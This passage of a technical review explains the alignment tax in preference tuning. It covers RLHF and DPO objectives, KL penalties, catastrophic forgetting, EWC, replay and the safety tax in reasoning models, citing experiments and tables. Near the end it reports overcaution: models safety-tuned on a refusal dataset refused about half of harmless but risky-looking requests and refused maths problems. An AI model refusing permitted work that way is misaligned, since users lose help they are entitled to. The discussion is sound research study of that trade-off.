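# Stability, plasticity and the alignment tax in preference tuning

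## Preference tuning, forgetting and two meanings of alignment tax

Preference tuning is the stage of a language model's training in which developers push it towards responses people prefer. It usually makes a model more helpful, but it can also lower the model's scores on things it could do before, such as translation or answering questions about a passage. Researchers call that loss the alignment tax ("alignment" is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend). The tax matters commercially because a developer who must give up ability to get good behaviour has a reason to settle for worse behaviour. When a test score falls, the model may have lost an ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it in the way the test requires, and it is hard to tell which has happened.

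### What each training stage optimizes

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) on an enormous body of text, so that the model gives a high probability to whichever token actually comes next. The loss, meaning the quantity that training drives down, is the average of $-\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ over all positions $t$ in the text. What comes out is a base model. It continues text, and it has no particular habit of following instructions, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, point out. There is a nice illustration from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels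 back to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories. (They chose the prompt to make the point.)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of loss, but the model now learns to predict good responses to instructions. For the InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge responses.

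Preference tuning works from comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0 means half the time, and a gap of 1 means about 73% of the time. The language model then trains against that reward, commonly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

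$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, and $y$ is a response generated by the model being trained. That model is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to $y$ given $x$. The reward model is $r_\phi$, with separate weights $\phi$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays fixed and is normally the model at the start of this stage, which in RLHF is the model after SFT. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This kind of training is called on-policy because the responses come from the current version of the model.

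The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree everywhere, and otherwise its value depends on their order. Suppose the starting model splits its probability evenly between two responses, and training shifts the split to 90:10. With the trained model first, as in RLHF, the divergence is 0.37 (using natural logarithms). With the starting model first, it is 0.51. If training shifts the split to 100:0, the RLHF divergence rises only to 0.69, while the reverse becomes infinite. The RLHF penalty is therefore large when the trained model produces responses the starting model would almost never have given, but fairly small when it stops giving responses the starting model used to give. Other methods reverse the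 order. For example, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) does so in "context distillation", which trains a model to behave without a certain prompt as it previously did with it.

Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL term on the grounds that it keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and keeps the responses varied. The term also limits how much the model changes, but they do not justify it as a guard against forgetting, and it is averaged only over prompts in the training set. If none of those prompts involves translation, the penalty does not measure changes in how the model translates.

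Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and the sampling. They start from the known solution of the RLHF objective. The best attainable model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and the awkward rescaling factor cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Put the result into the Bradley–Terry model and the loss is

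$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\rho(y)$ is how many times likelier the model under training makes a response than the reference model does, $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, $D$ is now a fixed set of such pairs, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The other symbols mean what they did before. There is no KL term to be seen. The constraint is still present implicitly, through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

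This loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can lower it by making the preferred response likelier or by making the rejected one less likely. Much of preference tuning can therefore consist of learning what to avoid. In an experiment on a single model with 4 billion parameters (weights), *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) attributes at least 96% of the growth in the gap to the rejected responses becoming less likely. That run used a length-normalized variant of DPO with an added SFT term that kept the likelihood of the preferred responses steady, so the share may well differ under plain DPO.

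### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

All of these stages update the same weights. When training on something new changes weights that an older ability relies on, that ability can get worse, and a loss computed only on the new data does nothing to prevent this. A sharp decline of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. It is the central problem of continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to train one model on a sequence of tasks. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the model would ideally minimize the sum of its losses on every task so far, but at any given time it has mainly the newest task's data.

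The stability–plasticity dilemma is the trade-off between keeping what a model has already learned (stability) and being able to learn something new (plasticity). A model with frozen weights keeps everything but learns nothing new, while a model whose weights can change freely during training learns quickly but may keep little of what it learned before. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) equates stability in preference tuning with preserving general capabilities, and plasticity with taking on human preferences.

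The classic remedies for forgetting fall into three families. Regularization penalizes changes to the weights or outputs that earlier abilities depend on. Replay mixes old or general data into the new training so that the loss still includes earlier tasks. Parameter isolation restricts new learning to chosen weights or chosen directions of change. RLHF's KL term has the form of a regularization penalty, whatever its original purpose, and Ouyang and colleagues used a version of replay when they mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's RLHF stage.

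### A cost of building, or a drop in a score

The idea of a tax on alignment is older than the benchmark results that now go by that name. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would need at least 50% more time than a project that cut every corner, or two years more, whichever was less. He assumed that both projects had the same ideas about capabilities and similar computing power. He was comparing whole engineering projects, not benchmark scores, and his analogies were space probes and secure operating systems.

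The researcher Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference (transcript in Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*) and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* lists the talk as the earliest recorded use, with Christiano's definition, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, counts extra developer time, extra compute and lost performance as part of the tax. Its scale runs from "No Tax", where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to "Max Tax", where aligning a system means losing all of its performance. Christiano's two responses are to get companies and governments willing to pay the tax, or to do the research that makes it smaller, and they make sense only on this broad reading.

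Machine-learning researchers adopted the term and gradually narrowed its meaning. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote of a possible "tax" on performance and tested for it by running the same evaluations with and without a prompt of fourteen example conversations. They used prompting and distillation rather than preference tuning, and the result depended partly on model size. The following year, Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF had lowered scores, relative to GPT-3, on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They called this "an example of" an alignment tax. Their paper did the most to spread this narrow meaning, though in it they also defined the tax broadly, as any additional cost of aligning the model.

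By 2026 the narrow sense has a formula. Kim and colleagues average a model's scores over a set of general benchmarks, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and call the average $C$. The loss is then

$$F=C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-C(\pi_\theta),$$

the average before preference tuning minus the average after it. This is clean, and it hides two choices. An average can conceal a very uneven loss: in the 4-billion-parameter experiment of *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, performance on an extraction task stayed within 5 points of where it began, while performance on a task called "router" fell severely. The other choice is the baseline. Kim and colleagues measure from the model that enters DPO. Ouyang and colleagues measured from the base model, which means that any damage from SFT counted towards their tax as well. Two papers can therefore report different taxes for the same preference tuning without either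 having made a mistake.

The meaning of "alignment tax" is still not quite settled. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists worse calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and less varied output alongside lower reasoning scores. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses "tax" for side effects on values other than the one a developer set out to change.

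The broad tax can be large even when the narrow tax is zero. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, separates lost performance from development cost and from delay. It provides the basis for an example, which uses invented scores here. A starting model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and after preference tuning it answers 65. The developer then has the tuned model write two answers to each question and keeps the better one, which brings the score back to 70. The final system has no benchmark drop relative to the starting model, but it uses twice as much computation per question, which is a tax of 100% by Leike's accounting.

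The reverse case is never pure, because the broad sense includes lost performance, but it can come close. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for RLHF, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second). The procedure added under 2% to the compute, yet without its remedy it produced visible drops on several tests. Compute was a small part of the total expense. Leike roughly guessed that, with salaries and labelling included, developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. The pipeline took about nine months.

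### What the drop measures, and what low forgetting costs

Even in the narrow sense, researchers disagree about what the benchmark drop measures. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) treats "alignment tax" as another name for forgetting abilities from pretraining, and Kim and colleagues call the drop a form of catastrophic forgetting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, distinguishes forgetting, in which the knowledge is gone, from the alignment tax, in which training has suppressed knowledge that a careful prompt or a few worked examples can bring back. The distinction matters because lost knowledge needs retraining, while suppressed knowledge might need only a better prompt.

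Some drops in benchmark scores may be neither. Askell and colleagues found a small tax on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but they also found that changing the test's formatting moved scores much more. A small drop on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked for formatting effects.

The other open question is whether methods that cause little forgetting also produce alignment that does not last. A method that protects old abilities by barely changing the model may also preserve the old behaviour beneath the new, so that later training easily removes the new behaviour. This concern could be wrong if a small change in the right place is enough to alter a behaviour thoroughly.

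Depth is how thoroughly training changed a behaviour. Researchers have measured it by how far into a response the change reaches, whether it holds in new situations, how much it alters the model internally and whether it lasts. Durability is how much of a trained behaviour remains after later training.

The standard measurements do not test how durable the tuned behaviour is. Kim and colleagues compare their forgetting score $F$ with an alignment gain, which is the increase after tuning in the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Both numbers describe the model at the end of preference tuning, so a method could do well on both and still produce a behaviour that the next round of fine-tuning removes.

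## The view that the tax is forgetting

Researchers who regard the alignment tax as forgetting point out that alignment comes last in training and uses narrow data. The best-known experiment on the tax used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters that had been pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens of general text. The model was then tuned on about 400 million tokens, all aimed at making it helpful and harmless. Because nothing in those data protected translation or reading comprehension, these researchers would expect at least one of these abilities to get worse.

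Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, express the mechanism in terms of gradients. For one small step of safety training,

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{safe}})\;\approx\;L_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{ref}},\,g_{\text{safe}}\rangle .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ for the loss on some general ability. The gradients $g_{\text{ref}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ point in the directions in which the general loss and the safety loss rise fastest, and the angle brackets denote their inner product. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, the inner product is negative, and a step that improves safety makes the general ability worse. If they are perpendicular, the step does not change the ability, to a first approximation. Ordinary safety training takes many such steps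 without computing $g_{\text{ref}}$.

Sun and colleagues call this "one important source" of the loss and list others, including badly calibrated refusals and benchmarks that are sensitive to small changes. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, the 2023 paper behind the OpenLLaMA experiment, did not allow for other causes.

### The OpenLLaMA experiment

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits that paper, by Yong Lin, Hangyu Lin and colleagues, as the first comprehensive study of the tax. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data are public. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used the resulting model as the baseline for measuring the tax. They then ran ten rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model generated 32 responses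 to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the best response to each prompt.

During training, they tested the model on common-sense question answering (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

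Lin and colleagues then tried most of the remedies available at the time. They stopped training early, penalized changes to the weights or the outputs, restricted the update to a few directions, mixed in pretraining text (replay) and, in runs with PPO, raised the KL penalty. These remedies reduced both the tax and the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off curve than nearly everything else. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The researchers suspect that replay covered too little of the pretraining text. At most, it used four times as many tokens as the alignment data, which works out to roughly 0.1% of the pretraining text (their own estimate is 0.03%).

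However, reward and benchmark scores rose together when they averaged only the lowest third of the layers. They also applied a version of averaging that sets a separate ratio for each block of layers to Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. These gains are small, but if every increase in reward required a fixed loss of translation ability, averaging should not have improved both.

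These results don't establish that the model forgot, because scores that fall while reward rises fit a conflict between goals equally well. The translation metric, BLEU, counts overlap with a reference translation, so a model that has learned to add a friendly explanation would lose points even if its French were intact. The early rise in common sense is also hard to explain by overwriting alone, because changes made without regard to an ability should rarely improve it. Most of the remedies work by keeping the model close to where it started, which would reduce reward whether the cause is forgetting or conflicting goals.

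### Joint training as a control

Continual learning has a standard control for this. Researchers train a model on the old and new data together and compare it with one that saw them in sequence. Write $A$ for the score on the old ability. The total loss then splits in two:

$$A_{\text{start}}-A_{\text{seq}}=(A_{\text{joint}}-A_{\text{seq}})+(A_{\text{start}}-A_{\text{joint}}).$$

The first bracket is forgetting, since it disappears when the old data stay in the training mix. The second bracket remains even when the model trains on everything at once, so it reflects either a conflict between the goals or a model too small for both. With invented scores of 70 at the start, 60 after sequential training and 68 after joint training, forgetting accounts for 8 of the 10 lost points. The comparison is fair only if the joint model learns the new behaviour as well as the sequential one does, because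 otherwise it may have kept the old ability by learning less of the new behaviour.

Forgetting can be total even where there is no conflict at all. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, prove this for a linear model with weights $W$, whose old and new tasks use perpendicular directions of the input. In their set-up the loss on the new task works out as

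$$L_{\text{new}}(W)=s^2\,\lVert P(W-\Theta_{\text{new}})\rVert^2+\sigma^2\,\lVert (I-P)W\rVert^2,$$

where $\Theta_{\text{new}}$ holds the correct weights for the new task, $P$ keeps only the directions that task uses, $I-P$ keeps all the others, $s$ is the strength of the signal and $\sigma$ that of some slight noise. The second term penalizes every weight outside the new task's directions, including all the weights the old task depends on. Full training therefore drives them to zero, and the model ends up no better at the old task than if it always answered zero. Yet simply adding the two sets of weights together would do both jobs almost perfectly, and joint training would find a solution at least that good.

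Real language models are harder to test. A complete control would repeat pretraining with the preference data mixed in, and none of the studies discussed here did that. Lin and colleagues' replay and the pretraining mix that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT were limited versions of this control.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a proper control. It compares joint with sequential training for SFT and DPO on Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B. One of its joint methods chooses between the two losses at each step by a weighted random draw. With Llama-3-8B, joint training beat sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by up to 31% in win rate on preference data, so some of the damage came from training the stages in sequence. The paper also proves that for some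 datasets sequential training never closes the gap to the best joint solution, however long each stage runs. That theorem concerns DPO followed by SFT, where the model forgets its preference tuning. The control covers only the two post-training stages, which leaves open how much of what the model learned in pretraining would survive.

Sun and colleagues ran a partial control, mixing 10,000 general examples into 10,000 safety examples. Their results below are for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. StrongReject tests whether a model refuses harmful requests (higher is safer), and IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions.

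| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| DPO on safety data | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| The same, with general data mixed in | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| The same, with gradient projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

Mixing in general data (third row) restored the abilities but wiped out nearly all of the safety gain on this test. Gradient projection (fourth row), which removes from each safety step the part that would disturb the general losses, kept most of the safety and nearly all of the ability. Both fit in one 8-billion-parameter model, so a conflict between them is unlikely to be the main explanation for the third row, and most of the damage in the second row was avoidable. With SFT in place of DPO, mixing worked badly for both safety and ability: StrongReject fell from 97.3 to 71.4, while IFEval rose only from 57.1 to 58.6.

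In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured the gradients directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference and then on another, updating only a small set of added weights. Their score was the share of pairs on which the trained model favoured the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no change. Training on harmlessness after helpfulness cut the helpfulness score from 66.1% to 55.4%. In the reverse order, harmlessness fell from 67.0% to 61.4%. On a different dataset with a much stronger safety signal, harmlessness did not fall. The two objectives' gradients were close to perpendicular throughout, which suggests that the losses came from gradual drift rather than conflict between the objectives. The study had no joint-training arm and concerned preferences rather than general abilities, but its results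 count against using the inner product above to explain all forgetting.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

The best candidate for a real conflict comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with five passes of SFT over 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain has long reasoning that varies with the request.

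Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4% on three reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful prompts. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8% but lowered the reasoning average to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary instruction-tuned model that s1.1-32B came from. SafeChain had a smaller effect on both, lowering reasoning to 56.3% and harmful answers to 30.8%. Reasoning got worse as safety improved, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable. The 2025 survey includes inevitability in its definition of the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to reduce the tax, defines it more neutrally as any drop in reasoning from the model before safety training.

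One of Huang and colleagues' results does not fit well with a trade between reasoning and safety. Training another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain lowered its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%. They also trained on safety data alone, without reasoning problems, so their experiment cannot show whether reasoning declined because it conflicts with safety or because the model forgot it. The DeepSeek pipeline they were simplifying had a final stage meant to improve harmlessness and reasoning together.

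Training on short refusals does not always cause a large loss of reasoning, though the format of the data is a plausible cause. A model trained on a one-line thought a thousand times may learn to stop thinking. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same DirectRefusal data using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. The models became about as safe as under full fine-tuning and reasoned nearly as well as before, with slight drops on a few tests. On a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, LoRA did not give as good a compromise. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) even cites *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) as showing that shorter reasoning gives a better trade-off.

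Xie and colleagues, one of whom led *Safety Tax*, attribute the loss of reasoning accuracy to the source of the text instead. Safety data usually come from another model or from people, and training on them pulls the model away from its own way of writing. The researchers had the model reword the safety examples before training on them. Full fine-tuning of s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the reworded data, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, though the share of safe responses was 96.3% rather than 99.5%. Rewording helped much less with STAR-1, a dataset that includes reasoning about a safety policy, where it raised accuracy from 40.7% to 44.1%. Unfamiliar wording is therefore an incomplete explanation, and the rigid pattern of DirectRefusal may matter as much as who wrote it.

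Their most informative result came from combining reworded data with a memory-saving form of LoRA. The 7B model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score. At that size, and on those tests, safety and reasoning did not conflict. The same method did not change safety when used with the original data, which is hard to reconcile with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's success on that dataset, though the two groups used different models and training settings. At 32 billion parameters, where Xie and colleagues used full fine-tuning, reasoning fell from 68.4% to 60.1% even with reworded data. Resistance to one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) was also weaker, at 82.0% compared with 91.6% for the original data.

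Neither reply includes the joint-training control, so it is unclear whether that last gap is forgetting or conflict. Part of it may come from what these studies count as safety. After training on DirectRefusal, the 7B model also refused about half of a set of harmless requests that look risky. Xie and colleagues found that such models keep repeating the refusal sentence, which they use to explain why the models' answers to maths problems differed so much from the original model's. A model that refuses a maths problem gets the same score as one that has forgotten how to solve it.

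## Penalties, replay and data choice as remedies

If part of the alignment tax is forgetting, methods developed in continual learning to prevent forgetting should reduce it. The harder part is reducing it without also losing what preference tuning was meant to teach. Penalties for change, replay of old data and more careful choice of preference pairs leave the rest of the training procedure mostly unchanged, so their benefits and drawbacks are fairly easy to compare.

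### Penalties on the weights

The simplest penalty treats every weight alike. If $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ before the new training starts, the developer minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term acts like a set of equally stiff springs that pull the weights back to their old values. But weights differ enormously in how much they matter to a given ability. Springs stiff enough to protect the important ones also hold back weights that the new task could have used at almost no cost.

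Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, gives each spring its own stiffness $F_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 .$$

$F_i$ estimates how sharply the old task's loss curves upwards as weight $i$ moves. After training on the old task, the weights sit near a minimum of its loss, where the slope is about zero. Moving weight $i$ by a small amount $\delta$ then raises the old loss by roughly $\tfrac12F_i\delta^2$, so the penalty estimates how much the old loss rises. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the formula from Bayes' rule. They treated what the network had learned from the old data as a probability distribution over its weights and approximated it by a bell curve around $\theta^*$. Weights that the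 old data determine precisely have a narrow curve and a large $F_i$.

The numbers come from the Fisher information matrix, of which EWC keeps only the diagonal. In the form given by *Continual Learning* (2020),

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $x$ is an input from the old task and $\hat y$ an output sampled from the model. A weight gets a high value if nudging it would noticeably change how probable the model's own outputs are. The calculation needs only ordinary gradients and not much data. For the image classifiers in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples gave a reasonably stable estimate.

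An invented example with two weights shows the difference between the plain penalty and EWC. The new task requires only that the weights rise by 1 in total, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\delta_1+\delta_2-1)^2$, and the old task has $F_1=10$ and $F_2=0.1$. With $\lambda=1$, the plain penalty moves each weight by a third, which achieves 67% of the required change and raises the old loss by about 0.56. EWC barely moves the first weight and moves the second by 0.90, which achieves 91% of the required change and raises the old loss by only 0.04.

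Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in one fixed order, then in a second and a third. Without a penalty, the network quickly forgot the first order. The equal penalty preserved much of the first task but kept the network from learning the second well, while EWC let it remember the first and learn the second. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games in sequence, where a total score of 10 meant at least human level at every game. Agents trained without EWC stayed below a total of 1, while those trained with EWC learned to play several games.

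These results are encouraging, but they come from digit recognition and video games, so we can't infer from them how much EWC would limit preference learning. The nearest evidence is from Lin and colleagues' RLHF experiments, where penalties on weight changes reduced the reward along with the alignment tax. There are also reasons to expect EWC to be less effective in language models. Its estimate of each weight's importance holds only near the old weights and ignores interactions between weights. It also requires a sample of the old task, which for a base model means a sample of everything the model learned in pretraining.

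The "old task" in the formula can also be something other than a general ability. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), for example, uses a Fisher-weighted penalty inspired by EWC to protect a model's alignment while developers fine-tune it for something else.

### Penalties on the outputs

A distillation penalty lets the weights move as they like and penalizes changes in what the model produces. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the old model, runs both models on a set of inputs $D'$, and adds

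$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

to the new loss. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the frozen copy and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. RLHF's KL term has the same purpose of limiting change in the outputs, with the two models in the opposite order.

Weight penalties and output penalties are closely related. For small changes $\delta_i$ in the weights, the divergence used as an output penalty is approximately $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$, where $F_{ij}$ are the entries of the full Fisher matrix measured on the same inputs. EWC's penalty keeps only the terms with $i=j$. The choice of inputs may therefore matter more than the choice between penalizing weights and penalizing outputs. EWC measures change on the old task's data, whereas RLHF measures it on the prompts used for preference tuning.

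In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report a case in which a KL penalty did little to preserve instruction-following during SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long solutions to maths problems. Its average on six maths tests rose from 38.0% to 48.0%, but its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 73.9% to 54.4%. With a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5, the model scored 47.1% on maths and 55.4% on IFEval. The penalty therefore recovered only 1 of the 19.5 points lost on IFEval and lowered the maths average by 0.9 points. Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were similar, although the paper reports only one strength of penalty.

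Their own method worked better. Proximal SFT compares the probability of each training token with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the model makes the token more than 28% likelier than the copy does, that token stops contributing to the update until the researchers refresh the copy. The refreshing turns out to be important:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT on maths | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | IFEval |
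|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3 | 73.9 |
| Plain SFT | 22.1 | 54.4 |
| Proximal SFT, copy never refreshed | 13.0 | 76.5 |
| Proximal SFT, copy refreshed every 8 steps | 19.4 | 73.0 |

A fixed anchor preserved instruction following but blocked most of the new learning. With a moving anchor, the model achieved most of the improvement in maths and lost less than one point on IFEval.

Zhu and colleagues then tried proximal SFT before preference tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, then applied ordinary DPO. After the first stage, proximal SFT was slightly behind plain SFT on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses (11.8% against 12.2%, adjusted for length). After DPO, the model that started with proximal SFT was ahead, 23.3% to 17.0%, and had kept more of its general ability. Constraining SFT therefore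 did not reduce preference learning by the end in this case, but the experiment did not test constraining DPO itself.

### A worked example of RLHF's KL penalty

The drawback of RLHF's own penalty is easiest to see with a prompt that has only two possible responses. Suppose the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer one has a reward 1 higher. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\exp(r/\beta)$, as in the derivation of DPO, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the difference in reward affects this policy, so the rewards of the common and rarer responses can be set to 0 and 1 respectively.

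With $\beta=0.5$, the rarer response's share is multiplied by $e^{2}\approx7.39$. The two shares become 0.9 and 0.739, and after rescaling the rarer response has a probability of about 0.45. The KL divergence from the starting model is

$$0.451\ln\frac{0.451}{0.1}+0.549\ln\frac{0.549}{0.9}\approx0.41\ \text{nats},$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.45, which is 39% of the possible gain. The penalty has given up the other 61%.

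With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$. The rarer response reaches a probability of about 0.9996, at a divergence of about 2.3 nats, and almost all of the possible gain is kept. The divergence can never exceed $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats, which is its value for a complete switch to the rarer response. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty for that switch is 0.23, well below the 0.9 of extra reward. At $\beta=0.5$ the penalty is 1.15, which is more than the extra reward, so a complete switch is not worth it.

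The outcome also depends on how rare the better response was. If its starting probability had been one in a million, $\beta=0.1$ would have raised it only to about 2%. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the exponential weighting reduces variety by concentrating the model on a single response. In the 90:10 example, this happens at $\beta=0.1$, but at $\beta=0.5$ variety increases and the split becomes 55:45.

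The penalty gives limited protection against forgetting because it covers only the training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that increasing it was not enough to protect reading comprehension. On the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, they tried values of $\beta$ up to 2.0, a hundred times their default, and measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 (a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer) still did not fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. Human ratings were best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2.

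*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also gives the KL term a minor role, attributing reinforcement learning's low forgetting mainly to its on-policy data.

### Replay in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data themselves were critical. They added a third term to the RLHF objective,

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big],$$

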